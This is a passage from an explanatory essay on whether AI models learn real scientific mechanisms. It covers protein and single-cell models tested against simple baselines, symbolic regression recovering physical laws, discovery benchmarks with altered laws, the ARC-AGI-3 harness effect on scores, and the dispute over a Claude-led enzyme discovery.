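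ESM-2 might store the information it uses to predict contacts between residues as one record per protein family, or as smaller patterns that many families share. Researchers tested this by hiding a whole sequence except for two stretches of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, then revealing more residues until the model predicted the contact again. Residues next to the two stretches were about three times as effective as random ones, whereas residues from anywhere in the protein should help about equally if the model had to recognise the family. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 did not predict a contact between two helices with 13 neighbouring residues revealed on each side, but predicted it fully with 14.

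A rough count of parameters points the same way. Take 20,000 protein families with an average length of 256 residues. Storing a number for every pair of positions and every pair of amino acids would need

20,000 × (256² / 2) × 20² ≈ 260 billion parameters.

If each residue has only about four contacts that matter, the total falls to

20,000 × (256 × 4 / 2) × 20² ≈ 4 billion parameters.

ESM-2 stops improving much at about 3 billion parameters. This only shows that the model could store a collection of local contact patterns, but together with the masking test, it makes this the most likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that the model also recognises whole folds.

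Such a collection can still be very useful. Biohub reports that its new models designed proteins that bind their targets in laboratory experiments. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes earlier searches in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new ligands, of about the same quality, as measured structures did. These experiments show that the predictions work for those purposes. They don't show whether the models use physics, because good contact patterns could lead to the same results.

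### Predicting what a gene change does to a cell

Biologists can measure how active each gene in a cell is by counting the RNA copies made from it. A single-cell foundation model trains on such counts from millions of separate cells, most of which have not been experimentally altered. It typically learns to predict some genes' activity from the activity of the rest. Its developers hope that it also learns how genes affect one another, so that it can predict what happens when someone switches a gene on or off. This is difficult because, as the two-gene example showed, observations alone may not be enough to tell which gene affects which.

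*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep learning models, GEARS and CPA. The first dataset came from a line of human leukaemia cells in which other biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then had to predict the effects of the remaining pairs.

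The researchers compared them with two very simple rules. One predicts no change at all. The other adds up the separate effects:

predicted activity = (activity with A raised) + (activity with B raised) − (normal activity)

Activities are given as logarithms. If a gene's normal value is 2.0, and it rises to 3.0 when A is raised and to 2.5 when B is raised, the rule predicts 3.5 when both are raised. It uses only the results of raising A and B separately, with no data on pairs and no other biological knowledge.

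Every deep learning model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule over the 1,000 most active genes. The result held for five random divisions of the data and for other measures of error.

In the full dataset, though, 5,035 of 124,000 measurements departed clearly from the sum. A model that captured how the cell works should have an advantage in predicting these interactions, because the additive rule by definition predicts none. But none of the models found interactions better than the rule that predicts no change. That rule can find some because a prediction of 2.0, when the sum is 3.5, counts as predicting that the two changes partly cancel. Such "buffering" was about four times as common as the opposite case, in which two changes together do more than the sum. The deep learning models also mostly predicted buffering, and they rarely got the opposite case right. For most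 genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction regardless of which genes had been changed.

A second test used three further datasets and asked for the effect of changing a gene that the model had never seen changed. Here the simplest baseline is the average result of all the changes in the training data. A slightly better one is a linear model:

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

Y holds the measured activities, and b holds each gene's average activity. G represents each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each changed gene, and W contains the fitted weights that combine them. No deep learning model consistently beat either baseline.

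The linear model also let Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues check what the foundation models had learned. When they took G from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average but didn't consistently beat the version with G computed from the small training set. When they took P from experiments on a different cell line, the linear model consistently beat everything else. Data from interventions helped more than data from millions of undisturbed cells, which fits the theory that observation alone can't fully determine the effects of interventions.

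To help keep the test fair, they asked the models' developers to review their code. They note that they used only four datasets, from what they describe as cancer cell lines. Geneformer's developers had left such cells out of its training data. The finding covers only these models and datasets, and doesn't rule out that a foundation model could do better.

### The average is hard to beat

Several other groups reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline outperforms the best deep learning models. *Systema*, a proposed framework for such evaluations, compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with averages of altered cells on ten datasets and found that the averages did about as well.

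Earlier papers had reported better results partly because their baselines were weak. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with the CPA model, with a rule that predicts no change, and with a method that passes effects along an inferred network of genes. According to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model in scGPT's comparison seems to have defaulted to predicting no change for any gene it hadn't been trained on. Predicting no change is a weak baseline because a model can beat it just by learning what altered cells have in common.

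A small example shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose that almost any gene change stresses a cell in the same way, so that the activity of five measured genes changes on average by (2, 2, −2, 0, 0). One particular gene change also raises the fourth gene's activity, giving (2, 2, −2, 1, 0). A model that always predicts the average has a correlation of 0.96 with this result, even though it ignores which gene was changed. If we measure changes from the average altered cell instead of from a normal one, the true result becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and the model's prediction becomes zero everywhere, so it clearly misses the only effect specific to that gene.

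The choice of metric can therefore favour or penalise a model, and is now the main subject of dispute. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that many benchmarks favour simple baselines, but that newer ones include metrics on which foundation models do better. The review says "the jury is still out" and calls for metrics that match the intended use. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition launched by the Arc Institute in 2025, scored entries in several ways for much the same reason. One of its measures is based on whether the predicted result of a gene change is closer to the true result of that change than to the results of others, so a model that predicts the same average for every change can't score well on it.

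Simple methods are still competitive in 2026 on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports this for four datasets. It compares its method directly with four deep learning models, none of them a large foundation model. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* takes another approach and builds its model around experiments from the start. It compares the model with scGPT and Geneformer, among others, and with the rule that predicts no change. That rule is easy to beat, so the average and the additive rule should be standard in any such comparison.

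### Choosing a change that tests the mechanism

Even with a good baseline, an experiment can be too easy to show whether a model has learned causes. In the earlier example of two correlated genes, a model that knows only the correlation will correctly predict the effect of forcing X if X drives Y, but it will be wrong if a hidden factor drives both genes. A useful benchmark therefore needs plenty of genes that vary together without affecting each other.

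A great many mutations have already occurred during evolution, and harmful ones are rare in the surviving protein sequences. A model could therefore correctly mark a mutation as harmful just because related proteins never have it. Filling a binding site with 11 phenylalanines is a better test because a prediction based on the alignment would still give the old answer, while one based on physics would give a different answer. However, nobody has measured the outcome.

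*A curated benchmark for cofolding models on kinase conformational states* tests models on a conflict of this kind where the outcome has been measured. It covers kinases, the protein family that includes CDK2, and selects cases in which a ligand makes the protein change shape and laboratories have solved the structure both with and without the ligand. Each protein-ligand combination first appeared after the model's training cutoff. A model that relies on memory should predict the shape the protein has without the ligand, while a model that has learned how the two molecules interact should predict the new shape.

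## From an internal representation to a stated law

If a model correctly predicted the kinases' new shapes, biologists would have good evidence that it had learned how the two molecules interact. But they still wouldn't have a rule to write down, because what the model had learned would be spread across its parameters. Bao's pendulum experiment had the same problem on a small scale. The conserved quantity it found was a polynomial in the network's activations with many possible terms, and Bao could recognise it as energy only by comparing it with the pendulum's true energy.

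Physicists write the same energy with two terms, one for the pendulum's speed and one for its height. To get from the polynomial to that formula, someone has to search for a short expression written in measurable quantities.

### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression automates this search, usually with a procedure that resembles natural selection. Suppose we give a program the mean distances a and periods T of four planets, in multiples of the Earth's:

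| Planet | a | T |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 |

The program starts with random formulas built from a, some constants and operations such as +, × and √. It scores each formula, drops most of the bad ones and makes new ones from the rest. A mutation changes one part of a formula, for instance by replacing a with √a. The program can also swap parts between two formulas. It repeats this process for many generations.

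The score has to balance accuracy against length. A simple version adds a formula's largest error, in percent, to the number of symbols in it, so that lower is better:

| Formula for T | Symbols | Largest error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 68% | 69 |
| a × a | 3 | 209% | 212 |
| a × √a | 4 | 0.1% | 4.1 |
| a × √a plus terms that cancel the last errors | about 15 | 0% | 15 |

The winning formula is Kepler's third law. The formula a × a scores worse than a, but a single mutation can turn it into Kepler's law, so such programs keep a varied set of formulas instead of only the current best.

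The result also depends on how heavily the score penalises length. If each symbol adds 0.001 to the score instead of 1, Kepler's law scores 0.104 and the patched formula 0.015, so the patched formula wins. Its extra terms fit rounding errors in the data and describe nothing about the planets. The search always returns a formula, even if the numbers follow none, as happened with the false force laws from the orbit transformer.

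The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations, so the search soon becomes too large for data with many variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) divided the search into smaller ones.

### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

In this method, the researcher designs a network whose parts match the expected structure of the problem, trains it on the data, fits a formula to each part separately, and replaces each part with its formula. Finally, the researcher adjusts the constants to keep small errors from adding up.

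Dividing the network greatly reduces the number of candidates to search. Suppose a law consists of one formula inside another, and each could be any of a billion candidates. A direct search has to consider all 10¹⁸ combinations. If a trained network already has a separate part for each formula, each can be searched for separately, for a total of two billion candidates.

Cranmer and colleagues tested the method on simulations of four or eight particles that attract or repel one another. They used a graph network, the design that Lemos and colleagues later applied to the real solar system. One part of the network outputs a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. A second part turns the sum of the messages that reach a particle into its acceleration. In Newton's mechanics the message would be a force, but the training doesn't require this.

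Whether the messages represented forces depended on how many numbers they could use. The table gives the R² for fitting the main components of the messages with the components of the true force. In the middle column, each message had only as many numbers as space had dimensions. In the last column, each message had 100 numbers, but a training penalty pushed most of them towards zero.

| Simulation | 100 numbers | 2 or 3 numbers | 100 numbers with a penalty |
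|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square attraction, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Inverse-square attraction, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

With 100 unrestricted numbers, the network can scramble the force in countless ways, because the next part can learn to unscramble it. With only two numbers in a two-dimensional simulation, there is room for little besides the force. In Cranmer and colleagues' results, the networks with short messages correlated with the true forces at least as well as those with the penalty in seven of the eight simulations, and the penalty failed on electric charges, although they write that the networks with the penalty had the highest correlations. The penalty did give the most accurate predictions in most cases, so here too the most accurate network wasn't always the easiest to interpret.

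Even a short message matches the force only up to a change of axes. Under an inverse-square attraction between two particles separated by x and y, one number in the message might be

m₁·m₂·(0.6x + 0.8y) / r³

This is the component of the force along a tilted axis. Someone who knows about forces will recognise it, but the formula doesn't show that the tilt is arbitrary.

The method recovered known force laws from the networks, and the extracted formulas predicted unfamiliar cases better than the networks they came from. A common type of network continues in a straight line beyond its training range, while a formula keeps the same form at any distance. If such a network has learned an attractive 1/r² force perfectly up to r = 4 and then continues at the same slope, its predicted force reaches zero at r = 6 and becomes repulsive beyond that.

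Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer, predicting how dense a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. They obtained a new formula from simulated data. Astronomers can inspect it and try it elsewhere, although it describes a regularity in a simulation and doesn't explain it. The researchers had to guess a suitable structure for the network beforehand, and for the particles they guessed one very close to Newton's. They also supplied each particle's mass and charge, and its true acceleration as the training target.

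### An exponent of −1.4991

*JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reports finding Kepler's third law in a model trained without physical labels. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, encodes its input as a list of numbers and learns to predict the encoding of a missing or future part, without having to reproduce every detail. JEPA-Anything divides that encoding into several components and predicts each with its own small network.

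For the orbital test, the researchers encoded simulated positions and velocities and measured the frequencies at which the components rose and fell. They then plotted each frequency f against the size of the orbit, a. In these terms Kepler's law is

f = √(GM) / (2π) · a^(−3/2)

and the fitted exponent was −1.4991, with an R² of 0.99999999.

The agreement is excellent, but it is weak evidence of what the model learned. A planet on an undisturbed orbit returns to the same position and velocity after every period, so any fixed function of them also repeats with that period. The raw coordinates would show the same repetition, and so would the activations of an untrained network with random parameters. Unless the frequencies came from the model's own predictions of future motion, Kepler's exponent was already in the simulation, and the encoding only had to preserve it. Cui and colleagues analysed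 a single run and reported no comparison with an untrained network or another model.

The researchers also supplied the orbit sizes and knew which relation to look for. Their line has GM = 1 for every orbit, so the test can't show whether the model would respond correctly to a heavier star. They call the experiment a diagnostic and concede that separate components "do not by themselves establish causal mechanisms".

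### Laws that no textbook contains

In all of these experiments, people chose the data. A language model can instead act as an agent that chooses its own measurements in a simulated laboratory and then states a law in words or symbols. This removes the step of extracting a formula from the network, but the law may already be in the model's training data. Newton's law of gravity, for example, appears in many books and web pages. If an agent reports an inverse-square law for gravity after two measurements, it may have inferred the law from the measurements or reproduced it from its training data. Researchers use the term contamination when the training data contain the answer to a test.

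NewtonBench, a benchmark by Tianshi Zheng and others, deals with contamination by altering the laws. It has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), and each one modifies a known law while keeping the units consistent. An altered law of gravity might be

F = K·m₁·m₂ / r³

where the constant K has different units from Newton's G. An agent could set both masses to 1 and measure the force at distances of 1 and 2. The force would fall to an eighth, where Newton's law gives a quarter. An agent that relied on memory would get this wrong, while one that trusted its measurements could find the cube after a few more experiments.

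Each area of physics has 27 tasks, which combine three levels of difficulty for the formula, three versions of the law and three kinds of setting. In the simplest setting, the agent measures the law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system whose other equations the agent knows. For example, the agent might see only a body's final speed and have to infer the force from it.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores the answers on these tasks in two ways. Symbolic accuracy asks whether the submitted formula is mathematically equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of physical constants. The other score measures the error in the formula's predictions ŷ over 5,000 test cases, as the root mean square of

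log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1)

where y is the true value. This second score can hide large mistakes. If the true value is 0.001 and the formula gives 0.01, the difference is only 0.009. If the true value is 1,000 and the formula gives 10,000, the difference is 2.3, although both predictions are ten times too large. Merely changing the units could therefore change the score, which makes symbolic accuracy the better guide here. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, does the judging, and most of the agents it judges also run on Gemini models. That would be a serious worry for essays, but anyone can check whether two formulas are equivalent.

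*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench gives the agent the relevant variables, so it tests only the search for the relation between them. A physicist has to identify those variables first, as Newton did with mass and distance. NewtonBench's altered laws also still look like laws of physics. An agent that has read thousands of formulas will try powers and products early on, which is a sensible inductive bias but may not help with a law of an unfamiliar form.

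Newer benchmarks give the agent less to start from. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses 15 basic scenes. The first is an ordinary room with three balls and a grey tile that has no effect on their motion, and each of the other 14 changes one physical law. The ordinary room is a control, because an agent that has learned to expect a strange law might report one there too. *SciGame* (2026) and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) include both real and altered laws. If the two kinds are equally complicated, the difference between an agent's scores on them estimates how much it relies on memory.

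*Model Discovery Agent* scores an agent's forecasts for interventions it has not yet tried, rather than the formula it writes. This is closer to Woodward's standard. It also treats two notations for the same physics equally, such as Newton's and Lagrange's mechanics, as a fair test should. The drawback is that an agent could forecast well without stating a law that people can read.

### One model with two scores

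ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, goes further by leaving out the laws of physics. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

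The set-ups differ in their harness, the program that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness must include any earlier information the model needs. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and compresses long conversations to fit the model's input limit. The table gives Astra's scores at four settings that control how much it reasons before each move.

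| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the Standard harness, Astra loses any findings it doesn't put into words or symbols. Its lower score therefore depends partly on how well it states the rules of the game for its own later use. The score also depends on whether the notes record unfinished plans and failed attempts, so badly stated rules can't account for the whole gap. But with its earlier reasoning available, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort with notes alone.

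The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI had already found the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many reports later compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

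With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels. A program that tried every possibility would need far more actions, so this is good evidence that Astra worked out the rules.

Some of those rules are written down. In its notes, Astra used its own compact notation for objects, controls and planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a small program for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols. Another of its programs compared the predicted state of the game with the observed one. This code is an explicit world model that a person can inspect, and Astra built it by interacting with a game it had not seen before.

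The step from these games to science is still large. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed rules and goals. A player gets exact observations, and the designers chose rules that people can discover in a short session. Scientists studying gravity had no guarantee of exact observations or of a law that people could discover so quickly.

### Could prediction error have led to general relativity?

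Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models can take the most important step in science, which is proposing a new explanation. In a letter to Maurice Solovine, Albert Einstein described discovery as a cycle in which an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, and logic leads from the axioms to testable conclusions. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) grants that AI is good at induction, or finding patterns in data, and is quickly mastering deduction, but he argues that it lacks a mechanism for the jump, known as abduction.

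His case study is Einstein's general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. He argues that if discovery were just data compression, it would be hard to explain how Einstein found the theory with so little data.

Mercury shows how little there was. Its orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law allows. In that time Mercury travels round the Sun about 415 times, or some 538 million arcseconds, so the discrepancy is less than one part in ten million. A learner that only wanted to reduce this error would also have a much easier way to do it. If the force falls as 1/r^(2+δ), a nearly circular orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury's extra turn is 0.10 arcseconds per revolution, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, which gives

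δ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷

Changing Newton's exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 removes the error in his theory's prediction of Mercury's orbit. The new formula is barely longer than the old one and doesn't involve curved space, so a symbolic regression program given only Mercury's orbit would likely select it.

So Zahavy seems right that prediction error alone would not have led to general relativity, but a machine could have used other clues. A body's mass appears twice in Newton's physics, once in how strongly gravity pulls on the body and once in how much the body resists being pushed. Experiments had always found the two equal, and Newton's theory doesn't explain why. Its predictions here are still correct, so a learner that only corrects errors would pass over the coincidence. A learner that also tried to shorten its theory would gain by treating the two masses as one, and Einstein took their equality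 as a starting point. Newton's gravity also acts instantly at any distance, which contradicts Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity, in which no signal travels faster than light. Deduction can expose this kind of contradiction, and Zahavy says AI is getting better at deduction.

The dispute is then about where the new assumptions come from. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He also accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that no one has described yet.

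One reply, *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To*, traces his argument to the idea that a model without a body, which has never fallen or held a weight, has no physical experience from which to imagine a new cause. Its title also rejects the demand that models make this jump. That is reasonable for anyone who wants a tool, since people could supply the assumptions and leave the derivation to the model, but it doesn't settle whether a model could supply the assumptions itself. Astra inferred hidden rules without a body, which weakens the claim about bodies a little, but those rules were combinations of familiar ideas such as movement and obstacles.

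If what is missing is physical experience, world models are a natural remedy, because an agent could use one to run imagined experiments. However, most current world models learn by reducing prediction error, and the case of Mercury shows that this signal is too weak. The video generators that failed to keep a ball moving at a constant speed would also be poorly suited to such experiments.

Zahavy's claim is hard to test directly because every current language model has read about relativity. Someone could train a model only on text from before 1915 and ask it to reconcile gravity with the rule that nothing travels faster than light. Success would be strong evidence against the claim, but failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from that period and the model would be weaker overall.

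### Who found the enzyme system?

Unpublished research can also contaminate a test, and outsiders may have no way to check. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new system of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples". About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles the one in CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes.

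Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre says it shared key findings about the enzymes while doing so. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that he was concerned Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

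Nobody has produced evidence that Mestre's work reached the model. The two sides also disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes, and claims credit only for finding the pattern beside it and proposing that the two form a system. Mestre says his Copenhagen group had made that connection more than a year earlier. If both accounts are accurate, the two groups found the same thing independently, and Mestre's group found it first.

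The published result alone can't show which account is right, because an agent that recognised the pattern in the database would report the same DNA as one whose training had included a draft about it. Anthropic could help by letting outsiders examine its training data. A more direct test would be to give the same database and prompt to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group first used Claude. If that model also picked out the pattern, Claude could plausibly have found it without the group's help. If it didn't, the reason might only be that an older model is less capable.

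The scientists' instructions also contributed to the result, because asking for interesting reverse transcriptases directed the search to one family of enzymes. People carried out the laboratory work afterwards. The agents sifted a very large collection and noticed something that deserved a closer look, which Anthropic says would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

So far, the two groups have publicly described only a regularity in DNA. Nobody has shown what the system does or that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who was not involved, told Scripps News that the results don't yet give a mechanistic picture. To get one, biologists will have to remove or alter parts of the system and see what changes in the virus or its host.
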